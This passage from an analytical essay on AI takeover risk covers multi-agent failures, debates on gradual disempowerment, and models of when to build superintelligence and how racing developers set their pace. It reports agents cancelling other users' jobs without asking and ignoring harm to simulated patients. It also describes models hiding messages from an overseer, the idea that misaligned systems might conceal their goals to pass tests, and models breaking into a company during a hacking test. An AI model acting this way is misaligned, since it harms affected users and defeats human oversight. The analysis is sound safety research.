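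They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable systems are better at pursuing their separate interests, or their shared interest against everyone else. Critch's production web involves both, since the firms compete with each other and together exclude people.

### Teams of agents compared with a single agent

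Two recent sets of experiments show that groups of today's models can do worse than one model working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to sacrifice.

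In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager split it among eight coders, all of them copies of the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but at most about 5 for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's behaviour on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

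Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often than agents working alone, and when they saw that it would miss sick patients, they more often ignored the problem or called it someone else's. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

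That figure probably overstates how well the explanation works. Testing and noticing harm account for only about 30% of the gap. Attempts at a fix account for another 54%, but trying to fix the program is so close to making it safer that it explains little about why teams do worse. The model that labelled these behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

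The evidence on remedies is stronger, because the researchers changed the teams and measured the effects. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder to take responsibility for safety. The best results came from putting one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements first. On the sepsis task, this combination raised a team's score by 32 points, slightly more than the advantage of working alone.

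The agents in these teams shared one task, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people. It compared one agent acting for all users with a separate agent for each user, in 77 scenarios where several users need the same limited resource. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best remedy |
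|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen |
| Queue for a software release | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, 73% succeeded when agents were made to read their messages before paying, compared with 46% when the runs were simply repeated.

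Larger groups also left more work undone. In the computing task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Models from OpenAI and Alibaba instead often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

These failures caused the loss of money, appointments and, in the simulated hospital, lives, but no human lost the ability to correct the agents. The experiments support the claim that a group can behave worse than its members would alone. They do not show whether such failures would accumulate into a permanent loss of control. Most of the failures had simple remedies, but as Paliskara and colleagues point out, somebody has to be able to apply them, and groups of agents that form by themselves may have no leader.

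### Whether agents that serve their owners would prevent it

Suppose ten firms each have a different owner. Removing human supervisors earns a firm's owner 5, but it makes the economy harder to correct, which costs each of the ten owners 1. An owner who removes them is therefore 4 better off, whatever the others do. If all ten remove them, each owner gains 5 but loses 10, ending up 5 worse off. An AI that faithfully maximised its owner's wealth would still recommend removing them. This is why Hammond and colleagues say that aligning each system with its own user cannot prevent conflict between users whose interests differ.

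The owners could escape by making an enforceable agreement to keep their supervisors, and loyal AI might help them reach one. One critic, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks it would, because a small number of governments and companies would control the most powerful systems, and truthful AI would warn their leaders where competition was heading. The critic also disputes the economic argument, because if human labour becomes worthless, income still goes to the people who own the machines. Most of humanity might lose its influence, but the owners would keep theirs. That would be a concentration of human power and not a misaligned outcome, because the AI would be doing what its owners wanted. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

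Kulveit replied in the comments on the critic's essay that AI working for an institution would serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has little say in how. Kulveit added that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that owners' wishes can be influenced, since anonymous social media accounts with hardly any money can change what Elon Musk thinks. Another commenter responded that the English kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift, because Parliament's side beheaded one king and drove out another.

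Kulveit and the critic disagree about whether the people at the top of institutions really control those institutions, not only about what "aligned" means. Kulveit proposed a modest standard, under which an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes without egregious mistakes. The critic accepted this standard and still worried much less about gradual loss than about AI that seeks power.

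The critic's strongest scenario for gradual disempowerment involves many developers. About twenty frontier companies in several rival blocs sell AI that does not seek power but diverts some resources to worthless ends. Customers prefer products that flatter them, so warnings go unheard. Rival governments cannot make a deal because they will not let each other's AI inspect their own for hidden goals. The critic found this scenario coherent but thought it unlikely to go so far, partly because power will probably lie with fewer actors, who could coordinate more easily.

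### Whether a single provider would avoid it

A single owner of all ten firms would keep the supervisors, because each removal would bring in 5 and cost 10. If the firms had ten separate owners who all bought AI from one provider, each copy of the provider's model would work for a different customer, and the customers would still be competing. Critch's process could therefore occur even if one company supplied all the AI.

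A shared model is not enough even without competing customers, since all nine agents in the sepsis teams were copies of one model with one task. Copies also tend to make the same errors, which makes them less useful for checking one another. They may also be better at colluding. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which models hid messages from an overseer inside ordinary text, and were much more successful when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

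A single provider would still have some advantages. It could give all its copies the same conventions, which would have prevented most of the failures in the emergency-vehicle test. It could also put an agent in charge of safety, or refuse to sell software that removes human supervisors. With ten providers, a customer refused by one could go to another. But a single provider would have to want to use its position this way, and if it did not, customers would have no other provider to choose.

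### Whether slower change leaves time to respond

A sudden takeover might be over before anyone could react. The critic argues that gradual disempowerment would be easier to handle, because people could watch the problem develop and use AI to help solve it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) also objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to organise against AI and countries to adopt it at different speeds, so the trend could stall or reverse. But he also expects countermovements and decisions that become hard to undo, and he does not estimate which effects would prevail.

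In Critch's stories, slow change does not help much, because people welcome each step. He also wrote a fast version, in which automated organisations go from launch to covering the land with factories in little more than a year. Some officials worry, but the organisations give away houses and food, so governments are slow to oppose them. Kulveit and colleagues add that the firms that gain most from automation can spend their profits influencing politics and public opinion.

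People's power to resist shrinks as automation spreads. Suppose strikes stop being effective once AI does half of all work, but most people see the harm only when AI does 80%. Slowing automation would delay both points without changing their order, so a public that waited for obvious harm would still act too late. Jedlička thinks people may react to the mere expectation of superintelligence. If he is right, a slower pace would give them more years to act while the economy still depended on their work.

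## What more time does to the risk

Delay lowers the risk from misaligned AI in some ways and raises it in others. Researchers have longer to find alignment methods that work, people can learn from smaller failures where the danger lies, and governments can write laws and train inspectors. But faulty systems stay in use longer, a war or epidemic could happen in the meantime, unused computing power builds up, and developers who were behind catch up. Whether delay helps depends on the size of each effect and on when the delay happens.

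### State risk and step risk

A state risk builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. If the AI systems already in use have a 0.1% chance each month of causing a catastrophe, the risk is about 1.2% over one year and 11% over ten. Nuclear war is another state risk. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as switching on a system more capable than any before it. Waiting ten years does not change a step risk unless people use the time to make the step safer.

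Delay therefore adds to state risks and may reduce step risks. In an invented example, superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A year of research would cut that by one percentage point, while war, disease and the AI systems already in use would add 0.2 points of other risk. The total risk after a year's delay would then be about 19.2%. If research instead cut the risk by 0.2 points and the other dangers added one point, the total would rise to about 20.6%, even though the risk from superintelligence itself would fall slightly, to 19.8%.

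The distinction between state risks and step risks is clearest if a single superintelligence settles everything. If it served people well, it might prevent later wars and epidemics and so end the state risks. But if several developers each build one, each adds its own step risk. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is also a state risk, but superintelligence would not end it, because firms and governments would keep competing.

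### A percentage point a year

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He also guessed that each year of alignment research, meaning work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, would reduce that chance by one percentage point. At that rate, the alignment problem would take about fifty years to solve.

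McAleese estimated the risk added by delay using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord. Natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 1/300 of what a year of research removes. New technologies add more. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other man-made risks combine to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concluded that hurrying might be right if these risks are large or growing, because a well-behaved superintelligence would help people survive them. Spread evenly over the century, however, 8% is less than 0.1 points a year, so on McAleese's own figures a year of research still removes over ten times as much risk as a year of delay adds.

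The weak point is McAleese's assumption that progress is steady. One reader objected that cutting the risk from 50% to 49% is unlikely to take as long as cutting it from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grows exponentially. McAleese replied that he had expected the easy problems to run out, but had assumed that a growing field and more relevant experiments would make up for it. He accepted that he might have underestimated diminishing returns.

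This matters little in the first year and a great deal later. Suppose each year removes 2% of the remaining risk. The risk still falls from 50% to 49% in the first year, but after fifty years it is 18%, compared with zero in McAleese's version. If other dangers add 0.2 percentage points a year, waiting reduces the total risk for about 85 years, when the AI risk is 9% and another year would add as much risk as it removed.

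More recent guesses about the other dangers fall in the same range. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, gives two researchers' separate estimates of the risk of other catastrophes over the next century, assuming no AI takeover. The researchers were mainly considering war and engineered diseases. Delaying the full automation of AI research from 2027 to 2045 raised the risk by two percentage points in one estimate and three in the other, or 0.1 to 0.2 points per year of delay. If these estimates are about right, a year of delay lowers the total risk whenever it reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than about 0.2 points.

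Forethought expects longer timelines to lower the risk of takeover on balance, but more time could also make alignment harder. Forethought points out that today's models first learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to train them to act on human values. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would not start from human writing. If a long delay ends with someone discovering a method like that, the new systems could be harder to align, and much of the research done in the meantime might not apply to them.

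### Counting the people who die while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats these deaths as the main harm of delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it now gives each person an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below 97%. But this compares building it now with never building it, and few people who want a delay want a permanent one.

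To find the best date, Bostrom lets the risk fall as research advances. Let *m*₀ be today's yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400) and *p*₀ the risk if people launch now. If research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, its continuous rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Average life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

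Above that level, another year of research saves more expected years of life than the year's deaths cost. The wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the risk is already low enough. The formula gives these results:

| Remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is now 50% | Wait if it is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
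| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are worthwhile when research moves at an intermediate speed, and mostly when the starting risk is high. If research is very slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

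Bostrom also varies the assumptions. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, and so does reluctance to gamble with one's life. Expecting a much better life after superintelligence arrives shortens it, as does giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have the least to lose. These changes shift the dates, but in most cases they don't produce very long delays.

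Leaving out future generations makes a bigger difference. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Under the formula, the best plan is to wait nine years and launch at a 19% risk. Somebody who cared only about whether humanity survives would ignore ordinary deaths and count only other threats to everyone. If those came to 0.2% a year, the best plan would be to wait about 31 years and launch at a risk below 2%. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he set aside an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that any overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

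That has not satisfied the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk.

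Bostrom's *x* is also narrower than the risk of a misaligned outcome, because people might survive a takeover but permanently lose control. His formula counts that loss only if it shortens or worsens their lives.

### When a month is worth most

Bostrom thinks months of delay are far more useful just after AGI becomes possible than before, although we have so far treated them all about the same. Before AGI, researchers have to study weaker systems that may work differently. Afterwards, they can test the AGI itself in confinement and have it help with the research. He assumes that safety research would progress very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for about a year, then at its pre-AGI pace for several years, and hardly at all after that.

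As a made-up example, if research now removes 1% of the remaining risk each month, a month's delay lowers a 30% risk by 0.3 percentage points. If research removes 10% a month once the finished system exists, the same delay lowers it by 3 points. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years after the system is finished but before it is widely used. In some, it is also better to speed up development beforehand to reach that stage sooner.

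Nobody has observed this burst of safety progress, since nobody has yet had such a system to study. The pause would also come when a developer has most to gain from pressing on. A leader acting alone can pause only until its rivals catch up, so it has to decide when to use its lead. Suppose the lead is three months, and AI will eventually triple the pace of safety research. Pausing later then gives the equivalent of nine months of research at today's pace, compared with three for pausing now. But a company that waits may have lost its lead by then. On Bostrom's account, Anthropic's six-week postponement in November was the earlier, less productive kind of delay. Gan has tried to estimate the value of a month directly.

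### How much of the research AI can do

The case for waiting until AI can help depends on how well AI does research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this ability, choosing experiments and learning from them. Its eight AI research tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. For each task, 20 models and at least two human experts described experiments for the same coding agent to run on a single chip, with up to 40 hours of computing time. A model's multiplier was 2 if it reached a given score in half the computing time the best expert needed.

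Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout, so the recent gain is mainly in how quickly models reach a good result.

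Those tasks came with clear scores, which much safety research lacks. Nobody can score a method of controlling superintelligence by trying it on one and counting the failures. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the tasks, the multipliers fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Unlike the strongest experts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check that an improvement was more than luck. That habit would be dangerous in safety research, where a method that only seems to work could lead to everyone losing control of superintelligence. Jaffe and Sherburn found no wholly new component in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the experts' submissions.

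Models do worse at deciding which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in which experienced researchers strongly preferred one. It estimates that another researcher would agree with the preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Guessing would give 50%. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote over 90,000 research proposals based on the literature available in 2025. The proposals matched the broad directions that researchers took in 2026 but fell far short on concrete approaches.

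Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes a more encouraging result, from a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. In five to seven days they achieved an improvement of 97%, against 23% for two human researchers. A comparison with two people on one problem is weak evidence, but it suggests that models can already make quick progress on safety problems with a measurable goal.

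The remaining problems may limit overall progress. Suppose half the time in a safety project goes on experiments and half on choosing the problem and judging what the results mean. If the experiments become 2.3 times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.4 times as fast. Another year of the current trend would make the experiments 37 times as fast, but the project only 1.9 times as fast. A late pause will be worth many times an early one only if AI also gets much better at judgement and people can trust the AI that does the work.

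Better research assistants also speed up the work that makes AI more capable. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation. If it is right, developers will have more help during takeoff but less time to use it. Giving safety a larger share of the help could offset the lost time.

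### Whether warnings change what people do

A longer timeline gives smaller failures more time to occur, and each might serve as a warning. A failure lowers the risk only if people notice it, understand it and change course.

Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes a recent incident in which OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It came out only afterwards that OpenAI had for months been training models with access to what amounted to a shared message board. Many people became far more alarmed, and the incident added to a debate about slowing down that an open letter had already started. The case shows that accidents can change opinions, though changing what a company does is harder. It also shows that a fault can go unnoticed for months at a leading developer.

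Anthropic's conduct in February is less reassuring, since it replaced a capability threshold just as it was struggling to rule out, through testing, that a model had crossed it. A clearer danger might not have led to more caution. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's racing game were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and in Tan's model, even a convincing warning may not deter a developer that expects its rival to go ahead.

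Good tests could give earlier and clearer warnings than accidents. In one version of Bostrom's model, a new system's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. The average risk starts at 50%. Ignoring any safety work between tests, it falls to 20% if the system passes one test and 12% if it passes a second, but rises to 80% if the system fails the first. The best policy is to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they do not, which is better than fixing any launch date in advance.

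Tests become less informative if dangerous systems learn to pass them. If every system recognised the tests and behaved well in them, a pass would leave the estimate at 50%. Häggström raises a similar problem in response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that everyone in Washington would know if AI as capable as a country of geniuses existed. Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might conceal both its goals and its intelligence. The most useful warnings may therefore come from systems too weak to hide their faults. That is a reason to use some of the delay earlier than Bostrom recommends, before the most revealing failures stop.

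Warnings can also lose credibility. Bostrom notes that if calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the next warning will be harder to believe. A pause that comes too early may have the same effect, because people conclude it was pointless.

Governments need time to act even on warnings they believe. Forethought expects them to cope better if AI research is fully automated in 2035, because officials would by then have had a decade to get used to systems like today's. It also expects a slower takeoff in that case, so officials would see problems earlier and could use AI to help solve them. But misleading AI-generated material could make it harder for them to agree on what the problems are.

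### Whether to prepare for a short timeline or a long one

If a short timeline is more dangerous, people who want to prevent a takeover might do best to prepare for that case. They cannot assume that others will do this, because governments and donors would have little time to join in. Forethought accepts these points but argues that the choice of which timeline to prepare for also depends on how good the future would be if a takeover were prevented.

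Its two researchers judged that future to be worth 30–50% more if the full automation of AI research came in 2035 instead of 2027. The main reason was that a faster takeoff makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Experienced safety researchers may well manage that, since they can start work now. Donors probably can't, because new projects take years to absorb large sums, so Forethought advises them to plan for a date nearer 2035. Forethought's researchers also rated 2045 below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then, though they admit they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. They were comparing where effort does the most good, so the ranking is consistent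 with their view that takeover becomes less likely with more time.

### Overhang and the developers who catch up

An overhang is unused computing power or known methods that allow a sudden jump in capability once a pause ends. Suppose a three-year pause stops developers from training larger models, while the computing power available to them doubles each year. When the pause ends, they can jump straight to training a model with eight times as much computing power as before. Without the pause, they would have reached that level through three yearly doublings, and could have stopped after the first or second if something had gone wrong. A pause that also limited chip production, or made developers scale up gradually afterwards, would leave a smaller overhang.

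Cheaper computing also lets more organisations build superintelligence. McAleese worries that low-budget teams would have no safety staff and would be harder for inspectors to find. In the worst case, anybody could build superintelligence on a personal computer, and the danger would become a permanent state risk.

How a slowdown affects the number of contenders depends on who slows down. If only the leaders stop, their followers close the gap. Moonshot trails the best public model by about three months, so a three-month pause by the leading companies might let it catch up. It would probably take longer, because part of a follower's progress can come from copying the leaders, and during a pause they would release nothing new to copy. If everyone works at half speed, the gap grows, because a follower three months behind then needs six months to make the same progress.

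Over decades, new entrants matter more than today's leads. Forethought expects an American company to be in front if AI research is fully automated by 2027, but considers China about equally likely to lead by 2045. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, making AI companies more open about their work, and deliberately spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra competitors usually make a race more dangerous. The proposal could avoid that only if the slowdown also stopped competitors from gaining an advantage by neglecting safety.

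More developers need not mean more superintelligent systems, because the first system might disable the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model this as a contest between the first power-seeking AI and the second. Each spends the same time *T* developing before it can act. The first then needs time *A* to prepare an attack. The second starts later by a lag *L* and needs time *D* to prepare a defence. The attack is ready at *T* + *A* and the defence at *L* + *T* + *D*, so the first system wins if

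*A* < *L* + *D*.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 days and the lag is 15 days, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack and both systems survive. With a lag of 60 days, only the first system survives. Neither result depends on the development time *T*, so in this model the speed of takeoff doesn't affect how many systems survive.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose development takes a year, with nine slow months followed by three fast ones, and a second project starts six months after the first. The first project becomes superintelligent in month 12, three months before the second begins its fast stretch. The same six-month lag would matter much less if progress were slow throughout.

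The two arguments differ over what decides the conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a finished defence stops any attack, however capable the attacker. They acknowledge that the speed of takeoff would matter if more capable attackers were more likely to break through. A much weaker system seems unlikely to hold off a superintelligence reliably, so a slow takeoff probably does make it more likely that several systems survive.

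Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively consider that outcome safer. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single survivor probably wouldn't share them, but a large group would almost certainly include some systems that do. People could still die as bystanders in a long war between the systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that encouraging more projects to build such AI would make it harder for humanity to decide against building it, or to find and disable the dangerous systems in time.

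## One model in which both the number of developers and the pace vary

Developers set their pace partly in response to their rivals, so the number of developers also affects how long takeoff lasts. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models both together. In the model, competing developers choose how fast to go through the takeoff period, and their choices determine how long it lasts and how likely a catastrophe is.

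### How the model works

Each developer divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between serving customers, making models more capable and researching safety. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of takeoff (here, the automation of AI engineering) to 1 at the end. Better models speed up research, but computing power has diminishing returns, so doubling the pace of research takes four times as much.

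A developer at what Gan calls full speed puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and takeoff lasts 18 months. Halving the share for capability research lengthens takeoff to only about 22 months, because a slower developer has more chips by the time it does the later work.

The catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, which Gan attributes to misalignment. The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate at which it happens if it has not happened yet:

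λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × *e*⁻ˢ

Here *h*(*F*) is the state hazard of having systems of capability *F* in use for a month. *Ḟ* is the monthly rise in capability, and *k*(*F*) is the step hazard for each unit of that rise. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Each unit of safety knowledge therefore cuts both hazards by 63%. At the full-speed safety share, a year of research adds about one unit.

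Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state hazard is 2% a month, the step hazard is 20% per unit of capability, and capability rises by 0.05 units a month. The total hazard is then 3% a month, and a year of safety research reduces it to about 1.1% a month. If the developer pauses after that year, the step hazard disappears and the total falls to about 0.7% a month.

The total hazard over the takeoff period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ. A 75% probability corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

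### When a racing developer stops speeding up

The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers *H*. At full speed, the extra safety knowledge lowers *H* by about 0.108 and the extra month of exposure raises it by 0.026. *V* is therefore about 0.083, or 8.3% a month, and one month of delay would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

With three equal developers, each creates a third of the hazard, so one that delays alone for a month lowers *H* by only 2.75%. But it also receives its profits a month later, which lowers their value by 0.25% at the monthly discount rate, *r*, and it becomes less likely to win the commercial prize for leading the field.

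The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much timing affects who wins the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by *e* to the power κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a month's lead improves the odds by about 8% and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. A month's delay reduces a one-in-three chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 3 in the model, and each developer has another 1 at stake whoever wins, so a developer with a one-in-three chance expects a payoff of 2 if there is no catastrophe. The month's delay reduces that payoff by 0.05, or 2.5%.

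The two costs add up to 2.75%, exactly what the delay is worth to the developer, so it has no reason to slow down or speed up. Multiplying both sides by the number of developers, *N*, gives the general condition:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The last symbol, π, is the prize as a share of everything the developers have at stake together, here 3/(3 + 3), or one half. (Polborn's π is a different ratio.) For three developers, the right-hand side breaks down as follows:

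- *r* = 0.25%, the cost of waiting for profits
- 2*r* = 0.50%, because each developer counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates
- 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%, because a faster developer takes winning chances from its rivals

The total is 8.25% a month, and a racing developer turns down any delay worth less than that. Under a rule that set one pace for all three developers, none would gain or lose ground, and the whole hazard would count. It would then be in their joint interest to keep slowing down until another month of delay was worth only 0.25%.

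### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs come from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which in August 2026 proposed ways for the American government to slow AI companies. The example has three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

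Gan also has to estimate how much hazard safety research removes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, acknowledges that nobody has measured this. He assumes, as the assessors in the example would, that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and calculates how productive the research must be for a pause to have that effect. The benefit of delay in his model therefore depends on a guess about a different policy. He also assumes that half the hazard at full speed is state hazard, and that three-quarters of the total falls in the last three months of takeoff, when capability rises fastest.

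He then chooses κ so that three competing developers put exactly 50% of their computing power into research. The 75% risk for three developers therefore comes from numbers Gan chose. The model can show how the risk would change from that starting point under his assumptions, but none of its outputs are forecasts.

### From one developer to five

In the main version, Gan assumes that adding developers at a given pace only divides the same total hazard into more equal shares. The number of developers, *n*, therefore has no effect on the conditional risk, *R*(*n*, *T*), while the pace stays the same. Extra developers add danger only by making everyone move faster.

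The alternative is to fix the hazard per developer, so that each developer adds to the total. Gan reports that the total risk then still rises when the number of developers increases from one to five. His formulas give roughly the values in the last two columns.

| Developers | Takeoff, total hazard shared out | Risk | Takeoff, each adds its own hazard | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 months | 6% | 55 months | 4% |
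| 2 | 28 months | 53% | 20 months | 56% |
| 3 | 18 months | 75% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 15 months | 81% | 19 months | 83% |
| 5 | 15 months | 81% | 20 months | 87% |

In both versions, risk rises most when the number of developers goes from one to two. A lone developer has no competitors and bears all the hazard it creates, so in the main version it chooses the same pace as three developers under a common rule. Risk in the main version is the same with four developers as with five only because both groups have reached the limit, with 95% of computing power in research and none left for customers.

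When each developer adds its own hazard, the pressure to hurry is greatest with three developers. Each developer beyond the third makes everyone slightly slower, as in some of Polborn's examples, but still increases the total risk because the slowdown does not offset the added hazard. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more firms meant more danger, but their firms split a fixed pool of resources, whereas each developer in Gan's model has its own.

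How much a head start counts matters as much as the number of developers. If it counted for half as much, three developers would run a 49% risk, slightly less than two developers do at the original setting. Without any reward for being first, three developers would run a 12% risk, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But the prize alone explains only 39% of the gap, because the risk would be 33% if the developers still competed for it but each counted the whole hazard from its own research. The prize and the ignored hazard magnify each other's effects, since a developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives any advantage of speed three times the weight.

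In this model, requiring more safety research alone reduces the risk much less than combining it with a common rule on speed. If all three developers had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety research, they would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same share for safety, a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, provides for safety audits but lets each company set its own speed.

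### How far a common rule could stretch takeoff

The 6% risk under a common rule depends on an extremely slow takeoff, in which each developer would put only 0.06% of its computing power into capability research. Takeoff would finish in 69 months only because computing power keeps doubling every six months, growing almost 2,900-fold by the end. Companies that had nearly stopped developing new models might not keep buying chips at that rate.

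The main model leaves out foreign rivals, which are a more immediate problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. To stay ahead indefinitely, the leader has to keep using about 0.86% of its computing power for research. It would lose the lead after about 20 months at 0.5%, and sooner at the common rule's 0.06%.

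Some domestic rules can raise the world's risk while lowering the leader's own. A monthly cap on risk, for example, slows the leader mostly towards the end of takeoff, when the follower can catch up and has very capable systems but takes fewer precautions. A rule that delayed takeoff by no more than 12 months would be more realistic, but in the main model the best such rule still leaves a 47% risk.

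That figure might improve if developers could slow down at the right moment. In the model, each developer picks one research share and keeps it throughout. The AI Futures Project points out that a constant share adds most of the extra time at low levels of capability, when it is least useful. Slowing down towards the end might make better use of the same 12 months, as Bostrom's argument for a late pause suggests, but it would also give a foreign follower its best chance to catch up.

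### Longer and shorter takeoffs

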